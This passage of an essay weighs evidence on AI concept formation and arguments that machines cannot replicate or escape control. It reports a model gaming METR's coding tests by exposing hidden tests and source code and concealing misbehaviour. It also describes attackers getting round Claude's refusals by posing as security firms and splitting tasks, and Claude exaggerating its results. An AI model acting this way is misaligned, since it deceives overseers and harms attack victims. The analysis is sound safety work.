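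That evidence concerns the models' inner structure, so it bears on whether they form concepts by the same process as people. It may not apply to the strongest systems. The researchers needed access to the numbers inside each model, so they could not test GPT-5 or Claude.

### Concepts without a body

A model may have processed thousands of descriptions of roses without ever smelling one. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 words to find out how much this matters. Some questions were about features such as how exciting, large or easy to imagine something is. Others were about how much people experience it through each sense or through movements of each part of the body. For "flower", for example, they asked how much one experiences it by smelling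 and through actions of the torso.

People differ from one another, so the researchers compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of features on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| | Features not tied to senses or movement (out of 7) | Senses (out of 6) | Movement (out of 5) |
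|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini also learned from images. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for features that people associate with vision. The strength of that association accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement from one feature to another. For Gemini compared with PaLM, the figure was 26 per cent. This suggests that training on images helped, but GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and the companies disclose too little about their training for anyone to separate the effects.

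In the similarity task, by contrast, Studdiford and colleagues found that training on images had no effect on alignment, or slightly reduced it once they accounted for other features. They had few image-trained models to test. Pictures may also help a model judge how visual a concept is without helping it decide whether a lion is more like a banjo or a car.

Someone who thinks, as Rand did, that concepts depend on perception would expect the gap that Xu and colleagues found. But lacking a sense need not prevent a person from having a concept, since Xu and colleagues cite research in which people born with little or no sight represented colours, and responded to them, much as sighted people do. The ratings therefore show that models represent smell and movement in a less human way, but not that a model has no concept of a flower.

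People often draw on experience to explain even abstract ideas such as justice, which might seem easier for a machine without a body to handle. Someone thinking about art may mention a painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) asked 21 models to list four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, repeating the task ten times, and then sorted the responses into sensory experience and action, emotions and inner states, social matters, and words that merely go together.

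Leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, listed more associated words and fewer emotions and inner states than people did. The best model's mix of responses for each word had a correlation of 0.37 with the human mix, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. A second experiment with different words and categories gave similar figures of 0.33 and 0.91. Larger models were not reliably closer to people.

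The result was quite different when the models had to rate words instead of listing properties. They rated 751 nouns on questions such as how strongly each one relates to emotion. The best model's ratings correlated at 0.76 with people's, against a human ceiling of about 0.89. On this task, larger models did better. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can supply this information when asked, but do not use it as people do when they respond freely.

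The gap in the listing task may look larger than it is. The human ceiling of 0.97 comes from comparing two groups of people, and averaging over a group removes its members' quirks. One person's lists would probably match the group's less closely. But individual quirks would not explain why models from different companies resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

These experiments show that judgments of a model's performance depend heavily on the task. A researcher with only the ratings might conclude that models nearly share people's concepts of art and justice, while one with only the lists might conclude that they hardly do.

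### Similar answers by different routes

Models can also agree closely with people while processing the same material differently. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026), a review of research on language and reasoning, describes several cases. In one, people and models rated how natural sentences sounded, and the best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with people's when no picture accompanied the sentences.

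Pictures affected people's and models' ratings differently. When people read a passage of text before a sentence, their ratings move towards the middle of the scale, even if the passage is unrelated to the sentence. Their ratings hardly change when they see a picture first, but models' ratings moved towards the middle after a picture too. The researchers suggest that people can easily set a picture aside when they judge a sentence, whereas a model processes the picture and the sentence together.

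Doing better than people can also be a sign of a different process. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", a reader has to connect "holds" with "the man" and "are" with "the keys". People make more mistakes when such phrases are nested more deeply, because they have to remember the beginning of the sentence. A language model has the whole sentence available as it works. The larger of two versions of the Chinchilla model outperformed people on nearly all such sentences after seeing only two examples.

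Researchers quizzed models on patients with neurological conditions, once with brain scans and once without. Claude 3.5 scored 76.8 per cent both times, better than two of the three human experts. Removing the scans made no significant difference to most of the other models' scores either. The models seem to have worked mainly from the written symptoms, so a hospital that used their scores to judge how well they read scans would have been misled.

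Lappin concludes that models often match or surpass people at language tasks but process language very differently. He is less impressed by their reasoning, which he thinks is mainly sophisticated pattern recognition that works poorly on unfamiliar problems. The evidence that models process language differently is good, because changing the task had different effects on people and models. His conclusion about reasoning is less certain, because much of it is based on models such as BERT, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, which newer systems have surpassed.

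### Inherited concepts and new ones

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, argue that a system that gets good enough at predicting what people write will learn many of the concepts behind the writing, because a vocabulary is a store of ideas that earlier generations worked out. Very few people could invent number words, for example, but children learn them easily and can then keep track of exact quantities.

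This is an argument rather than an experiment, but it fits the evidence that even simple word statistics recover many human categories. If it is right, language models inherited many of their concepts from people. That doesn't sharply distinguish them from people, who also learn most of their concepts from others. But people formed those concepts originally, and a machine that could only inherit concepts would be unable to form new ones.

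The ARC-AGI puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, test something closer to human concept formation. Each of the original puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after some change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every enclosed shape with yellow. A solver who knows what yellow means still has to notice that only the enclosed shapes change.

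ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions. A player has to try actions, see what they do, and work out what counts as winning. The player must therefore find informative examples as well as draw inferences from them. People can solve all the games.

The best AI system at the release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In July 2026 the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the newer model scored 30.16 per cent. It scored 97.5 per cent on the original grid puzzles, so it was much better at finding a rule in examples somebody had chosen than at exploring an unfamiliar game. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

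The foundation also published a score of 99.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, using a different *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games. That harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage the information a model keeps available as it plays. The 62.7 per cent score comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, so only that score is suitable for comparing GPT-6 Astra with other models or measuring progress since March.

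The higher score still reflects real performance. A person who solves a puzzle with a notebook has solved it, and a model with a good software harness may perform far better than the model alone. But the harness accounts for the difference, so it would be a mistake to credit the whole difference to the model's ability to form concepts.

On either score, the results count heavily against the claim that machines can only repeat rules that people have written down. But a score measures only performance. It does not show whether a model tested a few sensible guesses, as a person might, tried many more possibilities, or benefited from training on similar games. To compare how models and people reach their results, researchers would have to study the order of a model's moves and mistakes, as Loo and colleagues did with "wudsy".

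OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that the test can no longer measure further improvement. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation says it is not claiming that the model has general intelligence. Its caution is reasonable, since a player can master all the test's games without being able to look after a child or run a shop.

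## Arguments that machines cannot replicate human intelligence

GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't settle whether a machine could ever match people at every mental task. Several authors argue that no machine could, and some conclude that people therefore have nothing to fear from AI. This section starts with the case for the opposite view, which these authors have to refute.

### The case that replication is possible

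The case is short:

1. *(Assumption)* Human intelligence is the work of physical things, mainly the brain.
2. *(Assumption)* A computer can simulate any physical process as closely as anyone likes.
3. A close enough simulation of a brain would handle questions and problems as the brain does.
4. Therefore a computer could match human intelligence.

Nobody has proved either step. Most scientists accept the first, but Arthur Samuel's dilemma about human will depended on denying something like it. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) mentions a principle that would support the second: if quantum mechanics is enough to describe reality, a quantum computer can emulate every physically possible process. The conclusion concerns only performance, so someone who accepts Searle's Chinese room argument could accept it and still deny that the computer understands anything.

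None of these steps limits how long the simulation takes or what it costs. According to Astral Codex Ten, a human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. If simulating one synapse for one second takes 1,000 arithmetic operations, the whole brain needs 10 to the power 17 operations a second, which the largest supercomputers can manage. But a single neuron contains about 100,000 types of RNA molecule. If such chemical detail matters, and each synapse needs a million times as many operations, a computer that performs 10 to the power 18 operations a second will take more than a day to simulate one second of thought. Both operation counts per synapse are invented for illustration, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

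Engineers would also need to know what to simulate. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped every connection between them. But they still could not model its behaviour as of 2023, according to Astral Codex Ten, and the obstacle is plainly not a shortage of computing power.

To get from "possible in principle" to "possible for us", the argument therefore also needs the premise that people can carry out a good enough simulation, or find a substitute for one, with the resources they have. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, gives a reason to think the resources needed are not astronomical. Physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures with human-level language. If that were a problem of explosively growing difficulty, evolution must have been extraordinarily lucky. Guerzhoy allows that it might have been,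 since no one would exist to ask the question on a planet without that luck. Evolution also had a whole planet and more than three billion years, so the resources needed could be far from astronomical in his sense and still be beyond any company's budget.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith accept that brains obey the laws of physics but deny that a computer can simulate them. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, maintain that a machine as intelligent as a person is impossible for mathematical reasons. That is the second edition of their book, and it keeps the core argument of the first, where Landgrebe and Smith (2022) set it out in roughly these steps:

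1. To build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), engineers need technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to build such technology is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
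6. Therefore an AGI is impossible.

By "impossible" they mean that it will never happen, and they say the same of a machine with the general abilities of a crow.

They contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, such as clockwork, which people can study in isolation and predict with equations. Averages leave out information needed to predict a complex system, and its behaviour depends on more of its history than the last step or two. A die has neither property, because a gambler can learn all she can usefully know from the average of many throws, and no throw depends on an earlier one. In a conversation between friends, however, a remark may refer to a joke that one of them made an hour ago, and no average of other people's conversations contains that joke.

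Landgrebe and Smith also hold that approximate models of complex systems must fail, because their errors grow exponentially. An error of one millimetre that doubles every minute will exceed 1,000 kilometres after half an hour. Overcoming this problem, they say, would take a mathematical discovery more far-reaching than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz, and they add that Feynman and Heisenberg concluded no such advance would ever come. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and tell people not to worry about an immortal AI dictator.

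William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, replied to the first edition in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He notes that "cannot" in step 4 might mean that nobody knows a method for modelling complex systems, or that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim, but their evidence supports the first. Their example of such an impossibility is the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable. They offer no comparable proof, and they often write of "known" or "existing" mathematics. Rapaport points out that before Newton, a physicist could have argued in the same way that nobody would ever understand motion.

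The comparison with perpetual motion fails for the same reason. A perpetual motion machine would violate thoroughly tested physical laws, whereas a better way of modelling complex systems would only contradict what some eminent physicists expect.

Step 3 is doubtful even if step 4 is true. Weather is a standard example of a complex system. No model can predict which days will be wet next March, but a model can simulate a March with a realistic amount of rain. Similarly, a machine only has to say something that a sensible person might say, not predict what one particular person will say next. Rapaport makes the related point that human intelligence covers a range, and a machine only has to get within it. Exponential errors ruin a prediction, but they need not take a machine outside that range. They would matter more for uploading a particular person's mind to a computer, because the copy would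 be a failure if it became a different person, even a sensible one.

The weakest step in Landgrebe and Smith's argument is the claim that engineers must emulate the brain. Rapaport likens the argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. He distinguishes *simulation*, in which a machine gives the same outputs for the same inputs by any method, from *emulation*, in which it also goes through the same steps. This is close to the difference between replicating human performance and replicating the human process. Landgrebe and Smith demand emulation, although their definition of AGI only requires a machine to cope with the world about as well as people do.

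Landgrebe and Smith say they consider alternatives to modelling the brain elsewhere in the book and reject them. But large language models were built without modelling a brain, and they can now do much of what Landgrebe and Smith thought no machine could do without such a model. In passages that Rapaport quotes, they call mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and argue that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Their first edition came out in August 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. By July 2023, Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, although he denied that it understood what it was saying.

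Landgrebe and Smith could answer that no model has truly mastered language, because models still make mistakes. Their examples are a machine that misses a pun and one that responds to a cry for help with a routine question. But people also miss puns, and some freeze in an emergency. Landgrebe and Smith also want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, whereas most passengers would accept a car that crashes less often than they do. A standard of perfect performance may well rule out machine intelligence, as they conclude, but it also rules out human intelligence.

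### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more precise argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept both assumptions in the case for replication, including that human thinking may be a form of computation. But the case also requires replication to be feasible, and they claim to prove that nobody could create human-like AI by machine learning in any realistic amount of time.

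They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who trains a program on examples of how people behave in various situations. They make the task as easy as they can. Ingenia has perfect data and may use any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and they stipulate that a suitable program exists. The program doesn't even have to be good. It only has to satisfy this condition:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

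Here *s* is a situation and *A(s)* is what the program does in it. *B(s)* is the set of things a person might do in that situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and the vertical bars mean the number of items in a set. The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like. The fraction on the right is the probability that it would do so by choosing at random, and ε(n) is a small margin that depends on *n*, the length of the situation's description.

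If there are ten possible behaviours and a person might show either of two, a program that chose at random would be right 20 per cent of the time. Ingenia's program has to beat chance by some margin. If that margin is 1/n, where n is the length of the description, then for a description of 100 symbols the program has to be right 21 per cent of the time. The training may also fail often, as long as its chance of success is not negligible. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem *AI-by-Learning*, and it is intractable according to their *Ingenia theorem*.

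A problem is *tractable* if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as n², and *intractable* if no method does. The table shows how large the difference is for a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

| n | Time for n² steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 2.5 microseconds | 13 days |
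| 100 | 10 microseconds | 40 trillion years |

Faster computers hardly help with the last column. A machine a thousand times as fast could handle an *n* of about 60 in the time this one takes to handle 50.

Results of this kind usually assume that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. A sudoku solution, for example, is easy to check, but finding one seems to require trying many possibilities (Quanta Magazine, 2023). Computer scientists call the class of problems with easily checked solutions NP, and the class of easily solved problems P. Nearly all of them believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it. Van Rooij and colleagues show that AI-by-Learning is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as anything in NP, so it is intractable if this belief is correct.

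Their proof is a *reduction*, which shows that anyone who could solve one problem quickly could also solve another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is *Perfect-vs-Chance*. The solver gets examples that each pair a string of ones and zeros with a single digit, 1 or 0. She knows that either some short program predicts the digit perfectly from the string or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and she has to say which is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is intractable.

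The reduction then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast method for solving AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its examples to Ingenia's method, treating each string as a situation and each digit as the behaviour.
3. Test the program that comes out on fresh examples. Repeat the training and testing several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, for example by getting 620 out of 1,000 digits right, answer that a perfect program exists. The promise rules out anything between perfection and chance.
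5. If no program beats guessing, answer that none can. Had there been a perfect program, Ingenia's method would almost certainly have found at least a mediocre one.
6. Every step is fast, so this procedure solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that is impossible, Ingenia has no such method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human-like until someone tests it rigorously. They say the same of systems meant to replicate a single capacity, such as language or reasoning. They don't deny that human-like AI is possible in principle, but they give that possibility little weight, quoting the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle.

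### Guerzhoy's objections

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy finds the mistake in step 2 of the reduction. He points out that Ingenia needed a method for learning from human behaviour, but step 2 gives the method examples that may have nothing to do with it, and there is no guarantee that the method works on those.

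The proof does work if Ingenia's method has to learn from every collection of data that a fast process could generate. But then it shows only that no fast method can learn everything that is learnable in principle, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s. It doesn't show that any particular task is too hard to learn, just as a proof that no fast method solves every possible sudoku, however large, wouldn't show that the one in this morning's newspaper is too hard to finish.

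Guerzhoy applies the same mathematics to a task other than reproducing human behaviour. Suppose Ingenia wants a program that sorts pictures into bright and dark, according to whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof would show that learning to do this is intractable, but it is trivially easy. Either the proof or van Rooij and colleagues' interpretation of it must therefore be wrong.

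Guerzhoy thinks anyone who wants to repair the proof will face at least two difficulties, one of which is defining "human-like" behaviour mathematically. Van Rooij and colleagues describe it in words, but their formal problem requires only that each situation have some set of right answers. Human behaviour has far more structure than that. People playing chess, for example, nearly always make legal moves, and a learner can exploit such regularities.

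She would also have to allow for *inductive bias*, the tendency of every learning method to favour some patterns over others. No method is better than any other across all possible data, but one with a suitable bias can do very well on data of a particular kind. For example, the networks that first succeeded at recognising everyday photographs were built to treat an ear the same way wherever it appears in the picture. Guerzhoy doesn't count the omission of inductive bias as an error in the existing proof, which doesn't cover particular methods. He admits that nobody knows whether a suitable bias for learning general intelligence exists, or whether anyone will find it.

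Nobody would say that a machine lacks human intelligence because it can't guess a spy's secret key, since other people can't predict the enciphered message either. This counts against a reply that a defender might make, that human behaviour includes examples as hard as any in Perfect-vs-Chance because people with pen and paper can carry out complicated procedures such as encryption.

Van Rooij and colleagues can partly answer the objection about data. Their proof covers only data that a fast process could have generated, not completely arbitrary data, and human thinking may well be such a process. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction excludes too little, because it still allows streams of gibberish that no person would produce. His objection seems decisive against the main claim. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published his reply in 2026. He adds that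 he hasn't proved the opposite, so learning to behave like a person might still turn out to be intractable.

Evidence from real models cannot settle the matter directly. After fine-tuning, the Gemma model matched people's answers about "wudsy" objects far more closely than Ingenia's program would have to. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that the experiment used simple situations, and that intractability shows up only as situations get more complex. That reply is fair, but it weakens their forecast. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that results in complexity theory mostly describe what happens in the limit, for methods that must solve every case of a problem. Even with a sound proof of this kind, an engineer would not know whether intractability starts with situations simpler than ordinary life or far more complex than any person could handle.

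### Lucas and Dreyfus

Two older arguments still come up often. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas based one on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem. Gödel showed that, for any set of formal rules that never contradict one another and are strong enough for basic arithmetic, one can construct a sentence that means, in effect, "these rules cannot prove this sentence". If the rules proved it, they would prove something false, so they cannot prove it, and it is therefore true. Lucas argued that a person can see that the sentence is true, so her mind does not work by those rules. Because the same applies to any other such set of rules, he concluded that no machine could be equivalent to her mind.

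The standard reply is that she can see the sentence is true only if she knows the rules are consistent. She could hardly know this about rules complicated enough to describe a brain, and her own beliefs may well be inconsistent. The physicist Roger Penrose later defended a version of the argument. *Paradigms for computation* quotes him as concluding that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" procedure to find out what is true. They might still use a procedure that is sound without knowing that it is, or one that sometimes goes wrong.

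*Paradigms for computation* also describes how people argued from Gödel's theorem that human creativity could not be computable, and predicted that computers would therefore never do one thing or another. Mathematics was the obvious candidate for something computers would never do. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Gödel's theorem never ruled this out, because it limits what a fixed set of rules can prove, and most mathematicians don't spend their time on the sentences it constructs.

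The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the AI of his day in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Most programs then worked by applying explicit rules to symbols. Dreyfus argued that people do much of their thinking differently, by noticing things at the edge of their attention, tolerating ambiguity, and sensing what is essential in a situation without listing the alternatives. Landgrebe and Smith think he was right that AI based on logic was bound to fail, because the logical form of a thought is only the end product of a small part of what the mind does.

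The usual answer to Dreyfus is that he had found the limits of one way of programming, not of computers. Later systems support both his diagnosis and this answer. Handwritten rules never worked well for recognising faces or following loose conversation, and trained models do both. At chess, however, rules and fast search got much further than his account of expert play would suggest. He had remarked on how badly chess programs played, and in 1967 he lost to the program Mac Hack. He protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not predicting what later ones would do. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

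### From incomplete replication to human control

Even if one of these arguments showed that no machine will ever fully replicate human intelligence, concluding that people will stay in control would require the further premise that only a machine that did so could escape human control. This is a stronger version of the hidden premise in the replication argument.

Landgrebe and Smith come closest to supplying that premise. They describe the feared future as one in which AGI machines develop a will of their own and break away from the people who made them. If AGI is impossible, that future is too, and according to their publisher's summary, no machine can be "evil" or "will" a takeover. But this would rule out only one way of losing control. Rapaport remarks, in brackets, that a machine that can't understand a pun might still rule the world.

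Much of the problem with the claim that machines cannot fully replicate human intelligence lies in the word "fully". A machine could surpass people at writing software, finding security flaws and winning arguments, yet have no sense of humour and be unable to learn to dance. It would not have fully replicated human intelligence, but its lack of humour would do little to help someone trying to switch it off. The more an author requires for replication, the easier it is to argue that replication is impossible, and the less that conclusion has to do with control.

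None of the other authors supplies the premise. Lucas and Dreyfus wrote about minds and methods, and van Rooij and colleagues mainly want to stop psychologists from mistaking AI systems for models of people. If they are right that such systems seem human but go wrong in a vast number of situations, that is a reason to supervise the systems more closely.

The anonymous reviewer at Astral Codex Ten suggests that Landgrebe and Smith may have found an argument against *alignment*, the effort to make an AI system's aims match people's, rather than against AI. Engineers often build things they don't fully understand, and if intelligent systems are too complex to model, nobody will be able to formally guarantee that they are safe.

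Landgrebe and Smith could reply that however complex a brain may be, a computer is a logic system, so its behaviour is predictable. But in a passage Rapaport quotes, they say every AI agent has to cope with an environment that complex systems generate. An agent that trades shares or answers emails responds to markets and people, so if nobody can predict them, nobody can predict the agent either. The premise they use to argue that AI is nothing to fear would then refute step 4 of the programming argument, and people would have to rely on noticing what the agent was doing and stopping it in time.

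## Whether danger depends on human-like concept formation

According to the replication argument, human-like concept formation is both necessary for danger (the "only if" half) and sufficient for it (the "if" half). A dangerous machine that forms no concepts would refute the necessity claim, and a safe machine that forms concepts as people do would count against the sufficiency claim.

Whether such machines exist depends partly on what "dangerous" means. In an *accident*, a system does harm that nobody wanted. In *misuse*, people use a system to do harm on purpose. In a *loss of control*, a system keeps acting against people's wishes and they can't stop or correct it in time. An accident can turn into a loss of control, as when a car's brakes fail on a hill, but misuse doesn't require one, since a gunman's rifle can work exactly as he intends.

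### Harm from machines without concepts

Norbert Wiener's 1960 article describes a man who programs his bottle factory for maximum productivity. Wiener points out that unsalable bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day and he can sell only 60,000, he will have about seven million left over by then. The factory can ruin him without any concept of a bottle, a customer or money. He can switch it off at any time, but he doesn't know that he needs to. Wiener compares this to ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position.

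The factory and Wiener's war-game machine are imaginary, but real programs have done harm in similar ways. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. To avoid overloading a machine, the program first checked whether a copy was already running there. Morris expected administrators to fake a positive result to keep the program out, so he made it install itself one time in seven even when the check found a copy. He badly underestimated how often the copies would check the same machine. After 70 positive results, a computer would have about ten extra copies competing for processor time. Thousands of computers slowed down or crashed. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for stopping the program, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

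On 6 May 2010, an investment firm used an automated program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts that tracked the American stock market. According to the US regulators who investigated, the program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. Share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. The recovery began after an exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Other accounts give more weight to other causes, including a London trader who placed orders he meant to cancel, but none of them requires a program that understood money.

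Few people would call either program AI, which makes them better counterexamples to the unstated assumption that only something that thinks like a person can escape human control. Morris wrote his program himself, and within hours he could not stop it.

An ability to form new concepts isn't strictly necessary even for a permanent loss of control. A defender of the necessity claim could reply that people cleaned up after the worm within days, and that the real fear is of a system they can never bring back under control. Such a system would have to get around whatever people did to stop it, and forming new concepts would certainly help. But influenza viruses get around vaccines by mutation and selection, without forming any concepts. At most, the defender can claim that a lasting loss of control is more likely with a machine that can match people at devising new plans.

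### Specification gaming

The bottle factory is an example of *specification gaming*, in which a system satisfies its stated objective but defeats its author's intent. Wiener noticed the same pattern in stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it from his son's employer after machinery at the factory kills the son. Wiener advised that when a machine acts too fast for anyone to interrupt, people should make sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they actually want.

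Current models do this too. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

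GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task disallows. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate of its ability depended on how METR scored such attempts.

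| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 67 per cent if the tester leaves those attempts out, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of its three figures a robust measurement, and the highest is far beyond the range that its tasks can measure reliably.

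GPT-5.6 Sol is capable enough that it may have many human-like concepts, so it does not clearly refute the claim that danger requires them. But it shows that having them does not eliminate specification gaming. Arthur Samuel had to stop a much simpler program from earning a perfect score by counting the squares on a checkers board. GPT-5.6 Sol could find more elaborate shortcuts, and METR reports that it also concealed misbehaviour.

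METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehavior. METR would be more worried if later models cheated much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### Misuse by people in control

The "only if" half of the replication argument assumes that AI is dangerous only if it can escape human control. Misuse contradicts this. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the clearest case, in which a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

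The attackers chose the targets. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to the attackers. People stepped in mainly to approve the next stage. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

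Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such requests. The attackers got round this by claiming to work for legitimate security companies and by splitting the operation into small tasks that looked innocent individually. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results and didn't get everything they wanted. This account comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude and could see only what the attackers did with it.

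The attackers remained in control throughout. They selected the victims, authorised each escalation and could have stopped, so a defender of the programming argument could correctly say that humans controlled the AI. But human control is reassuring only if the right people have it. Here the victims had none, and Anthropic had very little until it discovered the operation and began banning accounts.

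Claude was useful to the attackers because it could plan and write code, so the case does not show that all kinds of machines are equally easy to misuse. But the attackers needed Claude only to perform these tasks, and the harm to the companies that lost data did not depend on whether it understood, in Searle's sense, what a password was.

### Human-like concepts without goals or access

The sufficiency claim fails if a machine could form concepts as well as people do and still be safe. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that an AI system needs intelligence, goals and *affordances* (ways to act on the world) to pose a serious risk of escaping control. A person with locked-in syndrome, who may think clearly but cannot move, is their example of intelligence without affordances. They say that removing any one of the three would prevent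 most kinds of loss of control.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped to develop modern neural networks, leads a project to build a system of this kind, called *Scientist AI*. LawZero, the non-profit organisation behind the project, works on the principle that a system can understand the world to any depth without preferring that it turn out one way or another. The system proposed in 2025 has two parts:

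1. A *world model* proposes theories that would explain the data and gives each one a probability.
2. An *inference machine* uses the theories to calculate the probability of an answer to a question.

Suppose the evidence about a drug supports two theories. The first has a probability of 0.8 and implies a 90 per cent chance that the drug will help a certain patient. The second has a probability of 0.2 and implies a 10 per cent chance. The system would answer 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which is lower than the first theory's 0.9 because the calculation includes the less likely theory.

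A chatbot learns to continue what people write, so it may also learn to imitate their motives. Scientist AI would treat the same writing as evidence to explain. If a company claims on its website that a drug is harmless, the system would record that the company said so and separately estimate whether the claim is true.

A more formal version, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), also requires that training never reward a prediction for its effects. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can start a panic that makes it fail. If developers rewarded a system whenever its published forecasts came true, it could learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues avoid this by training the system only on a fixed collection of data.

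The system also checks its answers before releasing them. It compares the odds of a specified harm if it answers with the odds if it stays silent, and withholds the answer if

log(odds of harm if it answers) − log(odds of harm if it stays silent) > α

where α is a threshold that people set. If answering would raise the probability of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the difference is about 2.3 in natural logarithms. With a threshold of 1, the system would withhold the answer.

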